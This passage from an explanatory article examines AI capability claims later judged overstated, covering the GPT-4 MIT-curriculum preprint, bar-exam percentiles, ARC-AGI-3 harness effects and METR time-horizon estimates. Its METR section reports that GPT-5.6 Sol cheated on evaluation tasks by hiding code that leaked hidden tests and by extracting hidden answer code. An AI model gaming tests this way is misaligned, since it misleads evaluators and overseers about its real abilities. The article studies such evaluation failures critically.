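# AI capability claims that were later judged overstated

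## What a capability claim asserts and how it can be walked back

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do a stated task at a stated level. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that GPT-5 had only found existing papers that Bloom himself did not know of. Weil's post was then deleted, and OpenAI staff apologized (Nusca, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, 2025).

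Many capability claims hold up under examination. A claim is overstated if it goes further than its evidence, even if it later proves true. Companies, universities and government bodies make capability claims in scientific papers, product launches and social media posts, and most readers see only the final claim, not the work behind it. Several steps lie between the test and that claim, and a mistake at any of them can make the system look more capable than it is.

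### The chain from tasks to headline

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn to predict what comes next in a text by training on very large collections of writing. This enables them to answer questions, write computer code or hold a conversation. Developers cannot easily determine a model's abilities by examining its inner workings, so they test it. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that allows different models to be tested in the same way.

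A capability claim based on a test involves five steps. Someone picks the tasks, the system produces outputs, and a person or a program scores them. The score then needs to be compared with what people, earlier systems or a search engine would have achieved, because a figure such as 70% means little on its own. Finally, someone words the result for the public. Claims of discovery follow the same steps, but the task is an open problem, the scoring is a check of the proof or the laboratory sample, and the comparison is with everything already published by others.

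For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. The reviewers assessed construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and found a weakness in nearly every paper. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without outside review, so it may miss some of the tests behind product announcements.

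Fewer than one in ten of those benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter drew at least some of their questions from whatever collection was readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its writers chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

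The outputs depend on the test conditions as well as the model. The harness is the software that gives the model tasks during a test, manages its memory and tools, and collects its answers. Testers also choose the prompt. In few-shot prompting, they put a few sample questions with their answers before the real question to show the model what kind of reply they want. This is legitimate unless the examples give away the answer. Data leakage occurs when information about the correct answers reaches the system under test, whether through such examples or through training text that contains the test questions and answers. Researchers call the second case contamination.

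*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other ways a test score can overstate a model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, published it as guidance for outside testers. Models may search for benchmark answers online or find solution files in the testing environment. Testers may also adjust prompts on the same questions that later supply the reported score, which the guidance ranks among the most common and consequential mistakes. A badly chosen prompt can cause the opposite error by hiding an ability that the model has.

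Scoring a benchmark can involve judgement. About four in five of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer counts only if it matches the reference answer. About one in six used another language model to judge at least some answers. Such a judge can pass a wrong answer that reads well, so the International Network asks testers to check the judge's verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample.

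Only about a third of the benchmarks offered a comparison with human performance. Where one exists, readers still need to know who the people were, how long they had and what tools they could use.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is a mild case. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, and the problem arises when someone reads the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. A small change in wording can be enough to overstate a result. In the Erdős episode, one researcher's "listed as open" became "previously unsolved" in Weil's post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

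### An invented example

Suppose a company collects 100 legal questions from tenants to test how well its model answers them. Under fair conditions, the model would answer 60 correctly, while practising housing lawyers with their reference books would answer 90 correctly.

| Link | What the company does | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Drops 20 questions that require reading a scanned lease, of which the model could answer only 4 | 56 of 80, or 70% |
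| Outputs | Leaves web search on, so the model copies from an advice site 8 answers it would have got wrong | 64 of 80, or 80% |
| Scoring | Uses a second model as the judge, which passes 4 wrong but fluent answers | 68 of 80, or 85% |
| Comparison | Tests first-year law students without books, who score 65% | 85% against 65% |
| Wording | Leaves out who the students were and what the questions covered | "AI outperforms lawyers on housing law" |

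Nobody in this example lied. The model could not open scans, search was on by default, human graders cost money, and students were easy to recruit. Yet these choices made a model that trails the lawyers by 30 points appear to outperform them. An outsider with the 80 questions and the model's answers could expose the second and third errors by looking for the questions online and regrading the answers, but could not discover the missing 20 questions without the company's own records.

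### How chance enters the result

Even an honestly measured score of 60 out of 100 is uncertain, because a different 100 questions would have produced a slightly different score. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the measured value. If they repeated the whole test 100 times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 of those intervals would contain the true value. For 60 correct answers out of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to about 70%, and for 600 out of 1,000 it narrows to between 57% and 63%.

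*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of an accuracy score: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval because the benchmark is only a sample from that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence does not show a difference on similar questions in general. Public claims nearly always concern the general case. Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and in January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent evaluation practices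 as "only beginning to emerge".

Some claims are about the people who use a model, for instance that it makes a novice better at a task. Researchers call this improvement uplift, and they measure it by comparing a group that uses the AI system with a control arm that does the same task without it, usually with internet access only. A study without a control arm can show that people with a chatbot succeeded, but not how many would have succeeded anyway.

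Suppose the same company randomly assigns 40 tenants who have to fill in a claim form to two groups of 20. The first group gets the model, and the second has only the internet. Eight people in the first group get the form right, and five in the second do. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. Here it is about 0.5. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

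The trial has therefore given a null result, meaning that it found no statistically significant difference between the groups. A real difference could still exist. If the model raised the success rate from 25% to 40%, a trial of this size would detect the effect less than one time in five. The probability of detecting an effect of a given size, if it exists, is called the trial's statistical power. To reach the customary 80%, the company would need about 150 people in each group. A rival who announced, based on this small trial, that the model does not help tenants would also be overstating the evidence.

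### Four outcomes

How a claim can be walked back after an objection depends partly on where it appeared. People can delete their social media posts. Researchers can replace or withdraw a preprint, which is a paper they put online before peer review. In peer review, independent specialists read a manuscript for a journal or conference and advise on whether to publish it. Once a journal has published a paper, changing it normally takes a formal correction or retraction. Peer review removes some errors, but the 445 benchmarks had all passed it.

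The first outcome is that the authors withdraw the claim, which is not always an admission that the result was wrong. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) credited GPT-4 with a perfect score on a test of MIT course questions. One of its authors withdrew the preprint nine days after it was posted, with a note that cites missing permission to release the data and does not mention an error.

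Authors can also correct a claim in part, by changing a number, the wording or the scope and keeping the rest. OpenAI narrowed the Erdős claim this way after the original post was removed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025), which Weil co-authored, lists the achievement as "locating previously published solutions to 10 problems".

Other claims remain disputed. Critics have objected to them in detail, but the authors reject the objections and have not withdrawn the claims. Calling a claim disputed does not imply that either side is right. One example is the number of new materials that Google DeepMind announced for GNoME, its system for predicting new crystals.

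In the fourth outcome, later evidence weakens a claim but nobody retracts it. Early warnings that language models could help people make biological weapons are an example. Later studies can reduce the support for such a warning without proving it false, and a study of one generation of models does not test the next.

### Forecasts and fabrications

A capability claim is about an existing system, so anyone with access can test it now, while nobody can check a forecast about future systems until its date arrives. "Our model answers tenancy questions better than lawyers do" is a capability claim, and "models will replace housing lawyers by 2030" is a forecast. Authors often combine the two. Bubeck and colleagues, for example, call their contributions "modest in scope but profound in implication", given the speed of AI progress. Mathematicians could check the scope of those contributions in November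 2025, but the implications depend on what later models do.

An overstated claim can later come true as models improve. By early January 2026, two young enthusiasts had used a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, to solve an Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 Erdős conjecture. Neither result justifies the October 2025 statement, which was based on a set of literature searches. But anyone who concluded from the episode that language models could not solve open Erdős problems was out of date within three months.

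Overstatement also differs from fabrication. An overstated claim starts with real outputs from a real system but grades, counts or describes them wrongly, so a critic can often correct the error and recover a smaller, accurate claim. If someone has invented the data, there is no smaller claim to recover. Outsiders cannot always tell which has happened. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT disowned a paper that had influenced discussion of how AI affects science, and said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Student privacy law and MIT's own policy barred it from disclosing the outcome of its internal review, so the public does not know what the review concluded about the data.

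## The claim that GPT-4 could solve MIT's mathematics and computer science curriculum

On 15 June 2023, Iddo Drori, a computer scientist at Boston University, posted a preprint in which Zhang and colleagues reported a perfect score for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, on questions from the courses that MIT requires for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The code behind the result let GPT-4 keep answering a question until a separate call to GPT-4, which had the official solution, accepted the answer. Three MIT students published a detailed critique within two days, and one of the preprint's authors withdrew it on 24 June.

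### The test and the reported scores

Zhang and colleagues gathered problem sets, exams and other assignments from 30 courses, together with the official solutions. These contained 1,679 questions, which they divided into 4,550 parts. For the headline result, they used a test set of 288 questions picked at random from those that had a solution and no images.

"Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models" compared GPT-4 with LLaMA and StableVicuna, smaller models that researchers can download and run. It also tested a version of LLaMA that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on other questions from the MIT collection.

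| Model and method | Reported score on the 288 questions |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 35% |
| LLaMA-65B | 39% |
| LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned on MIT questions | 47% |
| StableVicuna-13B | 48% |
| GPT-4, question only | 90% |
| GPT-4, adding similar solved questions | 93% |
| GPT-4, adding step-by-step reasoning | 95% |
| GPT-4, adding self-critique | 97% |
| GPT-4, adding expert roles | 100% |

GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, solved about a third of the whole collection. The abstract stated that GPT-4's perfect score excluded questions based on images. Across the wider collection, GPT-4's reported first-attempt score was lower on questions with images (79%) than on text questions (90%). On Twitter, the result became "GPT-4 scores 100% on MIT EECS [electrical engineering and computer science] Curriculum".

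The weakness lay in how an answer came to count as correct, not in the size of the test set. If the grades were sound, 288 correct answers out of 288 would put GPT-4's true accuracy on questions of this kind at about 99% or higher.

### How the pipeline worked

GPT-4 first received each question by itself (zero-shot prompting). A separate call to GPT-4 then graded the answer from 0 to 5, using the question and the official solution. A question counted as solved only if its answer received a 5. GPT-4 scored 90% at this stage, which left about 29 of the 288 questions unsolved.

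For these questions, the program found the three most similar questions in the collection by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar content. It added those questions and their solutions to the prompt, and GPT-4 tried again. The next prompt combined the examples with a request to reason step by step, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. In the self-critique stage, GPT-4 listed problems with its answer and wrote a new one.

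The last stage was expert prompting, which Zhang and colleagues introduced as a new technique. GPT-4 named the three experts most capable of solving the question, and the program then prompted it to answer as each of them. After this stage, no questions remained unsolved.

Each stage included only the questions that GPT-4 had failed so far, so the score could not fall. Zhang and colleagues read the rise as evidence that expert prompting improves on older techniques, but simply asking again might have produced the same gain. They reported no comparison run in which GPT-4 got the same number of attempts with the plain question.

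In this design, the grader used the official solution as an example of a correct answer, as in any exam, but the solution also determined whether GPT-4 got another attempt. Zhang and colleagues described the process as continuing "until achieving a perfect score".

### What the students found in the data and code

Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, who were studying electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, came across the preprint on the morning of 16 June and began to doubt the dataset within two hours. Zhang and colleagues had said they would keep the full collection private, partly to stop future models from training on it, but the students could examine the test questions and the code. 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), a Chinese news report from 19 June, gives their counts and reproduces part of the code.

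At least 10 of the 288 questions lacked information needed to solve them. Together with a few entries that were not valid questions, they made up about 4% of the test set. One question was a variation on "problem 2", whose text was missing. Another required an interactive terminal, which GPT-4 did not have, and a network address known only within MIT. One of the invalid entries was a statement rather than a question.

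Without lucky guesses, even a flawless solver could have scored only about 96% on this test, so the perfect score was a warning sign. Either GPT-4 had received the solutions in some form, or the grader had passed answers it should have rejected.

The students also found 14 duplicates, which were identical to another question or differed by a few characters. Duplicates make a test slightly less informative because they count the same ability twice. They are more harmful when a program searches for similar solved questions to use as examples, because the closest match to a duplicated question is its duplicate, which is supplied with the solution.

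To see how often this kind of leak occurred, the students compared each test question with its three examples. For each pair, their script divided the length of the longest shared stretch of text by the length of the shorter text. Many test questions overlapped heavily with at least one example. Some examples matched the question word for word, so those prompts contained the answer.

High overlap does not always mean that the answer leaked. Zhang and colleagues placed a problem's introduction in front of each of its parts, so two parts can share most of their text but ask for different things. Even then, the solution to one part may give away some of the work for another. The answer clearly did leak where questions matched word for word.

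The code also contained a programming error that swapped the test question and the expert's name in the zero-shot prompts of the expert stage. This probably lowered the scores, if it affected them at all, but it meant that GPT-4 did not receive the prompts described in the paper.

The retry loop had a larger potential effect. For each question, the program worked through three experts. With each expert, it tried up to three prompts: the plain question, the question with examples, and the question with examples and step-by-step reasoning. It stopped as soon as the grader accepted an answer. If the grader rejected all three answers, the program tried up to two rounds of critique, with another grade after each. GPT-4 could produce as many as 15 graded answers to a single question. One of the critique prompts began, "Please provide feedback on the following incorrect answer", which told GPT-4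 that the answer was wrong, a fact the program could establish only by using the official solution.

About 46 of the test questions, or roughly 16%, were multiple choice. Learning that an answer is wrong is especially useful on these questions because it rules out an option. Even someone guessing at random among four options, without remembering earlier guesses, would find the right one within 15 attempts about 99% of the time.

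### GPT-4 as its own examiner

GPT-4 also graded its own work. The students warned that a model may accept a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake itself. Giving the model the official solution reduces this risk, particularly when the answer is a single number. It helps less with open answers such as proofs and explanations, which were the largest category in the MIT collection, with 1,821 of the 4,550 parts.

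GPT-4's grades can be close to those of human graders. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. They also used GPT-4 to grade the open answers, and had teaching staff grade a sample. GPT-4's grades were on average only about 2.75% higher than the staff's. Errors can cancel out in an average, but it gives readers some basis for judging the grader. Zhang and colleagues reported no such figure.

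The students tried to supply this check by running the plain questions through GPT-4 again and having people grade the answers. For the first 96 questions, about a third of the test set, roughly 58% of the answers were correct and 32% were incorrect. Each remaining answer was either mostly correct or responded to an invalid question. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* reports an earlier count of 62.5% correct. The preprint's score for this stage was 90%.

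Chowdhuri and colleagues described their figure as preliminary. They did some of the grading themselves and left the rest to volunteers with doctoral-level expertise who had contacted them after the critique appeared. They did not double-check the grades, but put the spreadsheet online so that anyone could suggest corrections. Even if the 96 questions were a random sample of the test set, sampling error alone would give the figure a margin of roughly ten percentage points in either direction.

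Still, the gap is too wide for these limits to explain easily. Even if every mostly correct answer and every invalid question counted in GPT-4's favour, it would have scored only about 68%. However, the students re-graded only the first stage. They also released answers from the expert prompts but had not yet checked them, so their figure does not show what the whole pipeline would have scored under sound grading.

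### Why retrying against an answer key inflates a score

Some invented numbers show how a retry loop can turn a weak model into an apparently excellent one. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, and that the grader passes a wrong answer with probability f. An attempt can then pass in two ways. Either the answer is right, or it is wrong and the grader misses the error. The probability that one attempt passes is

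a = p + (1 − p)f

Suppose also that the attempts are independent, which means that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − a)^k, so the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − a)^k

If the model is right 30% of the time and the grader passes 10% of wrong answers, the probability that an attempt passes is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. The probability of at least one pass in eight attempts is 1 − 0.63^8, or about 97.5%. With a perfect grader, it would still be 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%.

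| Attempts allowed | Model right 30% of the time, perfect grader | Model right 30% of the time, grader passes 10% of wrong answers | Model never right, grader passes 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 60% | 19% |
| 4 | 76% | 84% | 34% |
| 8 | 94% | 97.5% | 57% |
| 15 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 79% |

The last column suggests how unanswerable questions could be counted as solved. A grader that misses one error in ten is tolerable in an ordinary exam, but in a loop it has many chances to accept a wrong answer, and the loop ends the first time it does. This can also stop the model before it finds the right answer to a question. In the example with eight attempts, only about 81% of the accepted answers are right (0.3 divided by 0.37), so the model scores 97.5% but has found the right answer to only about 79% of the questions.

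Even with a perfect grader that accepted only correct answers, the 94% score would be unfair because the answer key, rather than the model, determined which of its eight answers was right. The students compared this to an exam in which someone with the answer sheet tells candidates whether they are right and lets them try again until they are. In a real exam, candidates have to decide when to stop, and they hand in one answer. Retrying would be fair if the model could find its own errors, for instance by running its code on an example given in the question, or if it had to choose a final answer before anyone consulted the key.

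Real attempts are also far from independent, so the formula overstates how much retrying helps. A model that misunderstands a concept will probably misunderstand it again when asked to answer as a famous professor. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly in half the set and no chance in the other half. Its average on the first attempt is again 30%, but eight attempts with a perfect grader raise it to only about 50%, because the model still cannot answer the second half.

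The EPFL study shows how much GPT-4's score on real questions rises when only one of several attempts has to be correct. Borges and colleagues prompted GPT-4 in eight ways, the simplest of which gave an average score of 55.9%. If all eight had done equally well and their errors had been independent, at least one answer would have been right for 99.9% of questions. The actual figure was 85.1%. Using the most common of the eight answers, which requires no answer key, gave a score of 65.8%, so picking out a right answer whenever there was one added about 19 points. Borges and colleagues reported both figures and explained that the higher one assumes a user who can recognise a correct answer.

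In the MIT results, the retries account for at most the ten points between 90% and 100%. They cannot explain the first-stage score, because at that stage GPT-4 had made only one attempt and had seen no examples. If its true first-stage score was 58%, the grader must have passed about three-quarters of the wrong answers to produce a score of 90%, which would make it much more lenient than the grader at EPFL. Some of the gap between 58% and 90% may come from stricter human grading or from differences between the two runs, and the students' partial check does not show how much each contributed.

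### Replies and withdrawal

In slides for a talk in February 2023, before the preprint appeared, Drori (2023) argued that language models should get at least the same learning methods as people, including worked examples and several attempts with self-correction. Students do learn this way, and the comparison would be reasonable for a study of tutoring or homework, but it does not fit a claim about passing exams because the pipeline's corrections depended on the official solutions.

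The same slides, which predate OpenAI's release of GPT-4, already stated that the group's approach solved the entire curriculum, while ChatGPT alone solved "only" a third. This is some evidence that the perfect score came more from the procedure than from the model, although the slides are too brief to show whether the group used the same loop.

Three MIT professors who co-wrote the preprint, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, distanced themselves from it in a public statement on 24 June. According to Wccftech (2023), they wrote that Drori had posted it "without the consent of many of his co-authors" and after hearing of problems that needed correcting first. Solar-Lezama later told the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that MIT instructors had not given permission to use their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had (summarised in iSchools' *News Feature*,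 2023). The preprint had said that permission to release the questions was hard to obtain because instructors wanted to reuse them.

The withdrawal followed the professors' statement on the same day. Someone who reads only the withdrawal note would not learn that the score was unreliable.

The professors ended their statement with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." That also went beyond the evidence, because the faulty grading left the perfect score unsupported but did not show how GPT-4 would do in a properly run exam. Chowdhuri was more careful. 新智元 reports that he said his criticism concerned the study's methods and rigour, and that he did not claim language models could not pass MIT's courses.

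### What later evidence adds

The EPFL results support a more modest claim about the same generation of models. Scored on the most common of its eight answers to each question, GPT-4 earned at least 50% of the marks in 89% of courses on multiple-choice questions and in 77% of courses on open questions. When Borges and colleagues raised the pass mark to 70%, it passed only 38% of courses on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 could therefore have passed the written assessments of many technical courses at a lenient pass mark, but it was far from a perfect score. The study used another university's questions and left out project work, so its results do not replace the MIT figure.

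In August 2026, a committee at MIT (2026) wrote that AI can already do many of the problems and assignments that MIT classes use to teach and assess students. The committee was describing the models of 2026, so its assessment does not validate the results of the earlier test, in which GPT-4 was sometimes given the answers and could try again after each rejection.

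## Scores that change with the comparison group, the test software or the scoring rule

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. But the test takers in the comparison group were not typical of the people who take the exam.

### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

Most US states license lawyers using the Uniform Bar Exam, which combines multiple-choice questions with essays and other written tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored a total of 298 points on it. A score at the 90th percentile is higher than 90% of the scores in a comparison group, so 298 points can fall at very different percentiles depending on the group.

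Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's score of 298 was close to the 90th percentile among people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most February candidates failed the previous July, and repeat takers tend to score lower than first-timers, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. Martínez then compared GPT-4's score with the scores of three stronger groups.

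| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took a recent July exam | Below the 69th | About the 48th |
| First-time takers | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
| People who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

Part of the fall comes from leaving people who failed out of the comparison group. Suppose 100 people take the exam for the first time and 38 of them beat GPT-4, which puts it at the 62nd percentile. If 27 of the 100 fail and are excluded, the same 38 people make up 52% of the remaining 73, and GPT-4 drops to the 48th percentile. The 27% failure rate is an assumption chosen to match Martínez's figures, but GPT-4's percentile will fall in any group that excludes people who failed.

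GPT-4's essay percentiles are lower in every group, so its multiple-choice answers must have raised its total. This matters for a claim about lawyers because their work involves far more writing than answering multiple-choice questions. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. They had not used trained graders, according to Tech Brew (2024). All the percentiles are based on the reported score, so if the essay marks were too generous, even the 48th percentile is too high.

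The right comparison group depends on the claim. Martínez told NYSBA that first-time takers seemed the most accurate comparison. If the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer, he pointed to people who passed. The claim that GPT-4 passed doesn't depend on a comparison group, because the pass mark is a fixed number of points.

Martínez also thought the improvement over the previous model looked suspicious. GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th percentile, so GPT-4 appeared to have gained 80 percentile points, compared with about 40 on the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools.

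Martínez's first version is dated 8 May 2023, according to beSpacific, about eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his conclusion. However, they had not published a percentile, according to Fast Company Middle East, and Martínez suggested that OpenAI may have worked out the "top 10%" on its own. If so, the researchers could be right about the score even if OpenAI overstated what it meant.

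The prompt also affected the result. GPT-4's multiple-choice score was significantly higher when Martínez gave it worked examples and asked it to reason step by step than when it received only the question. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, made no significant difference.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

Test software can change a score much more than a prompt does. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of results for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one test harness and 99.9% with the other.

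A player has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a game after long trial and error loses points. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. A model can write notes and carry them forward, but the software does not keep its private reasoning, the text it produces before answering, which outsiders usually cannot see. The Provider Adapter harness keeps this reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation to make room for more.

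ARC Prize ran Astra with six settings for how much it should reason before each reply.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly affected Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, but changed it by 45 points with the Standard harness, where Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to put its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. The run that reached 99.9% also cost less than the one that reached 62.7%, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

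OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness five weeks earlier. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship model, had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it could finish commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to memory. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. After OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

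There is a good case for the higher number. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its own products, so the Provider Adapter comes closer to what customers get. Testing Astra with part of its memory removed would reveal little about what it can do in those products. The two settings are ordinary features available to any developer, and OpenAI says they do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

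The lower score is better for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and deciding what to remember is arguably part of that ability. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software makes some of these decisions, and ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the harness preserves.

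OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table listed this score beside 7.8% for Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the table made the improvement from Sol to Astra look larger than it was. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used its own harness.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, and TNW admits there that its launch coverage had left out the difference. If the two settings had also tripled Sol's score on the games behind these figures, Sol would have reached about 23% with OpenAI's harness. Astra's lead is very large in either case, but comparing 99.9% with 7.8% combines the effects of changing the model and changing the harness.

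Better harnesses help other companies' models too. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Clearing every level does not guarantee a score near 100%, because extra actions lower the score, but the result suggests that much of the gap between models on this benchmark could come from the software around them.

OpenAI's announcement also quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This referred to action efficiency in a Provider Adapter run, in which Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. According to TNW, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era. But ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems.

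ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, and Buntz (2026) reported them together the same day in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize has since said it will list labeled results from both harnesses on its leaderboard.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with the same test software and recorded runs, the result can depend on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule (METR, 2026).

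A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model can complete half the time. A horizon of 11 hours does not mean that the model can run for 11 hours, a misreading that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against. METR gives a model software tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

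p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

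Suppose b is 0.6 and a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two.

| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Success rate | Resulting time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10, or 40% | About 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 4 of 6, or 67% | About 51 hours |
| Count them as successes | 8 of 10, or 80% | About 161 hours |

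Doubling the success rate multiplies the horizon by about 20 because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50% far beyond the tasks that the model attempted, so the calculation also has to extrapolate. METR's real calculation uses many tasks of different lengths, but it is sensitive to the success rate for the same reason.

METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave Sol an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. This may be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. It may also be too high, because undetected cheating counts as success.

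Counting the cheating runs as successes credits Sol for answers it found rather than worked out, and gives a figure well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting estimate of 71 hours has an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be useful.

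METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed the results again. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, gave a single estimate of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

The choice of rule also changes how Sol ranks against its competitors. At 11.3 hours, it would be about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both.

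METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

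### Sakana's faster GPU code

METR looked for cheating before publishing a result, but Sakana AI, a Japanese company, missed much of the cheating in its results when it announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system used language models to write kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices on a graphics processor (GPU). CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing such programs. Faster kernels would make AI models cheaper to train and run.

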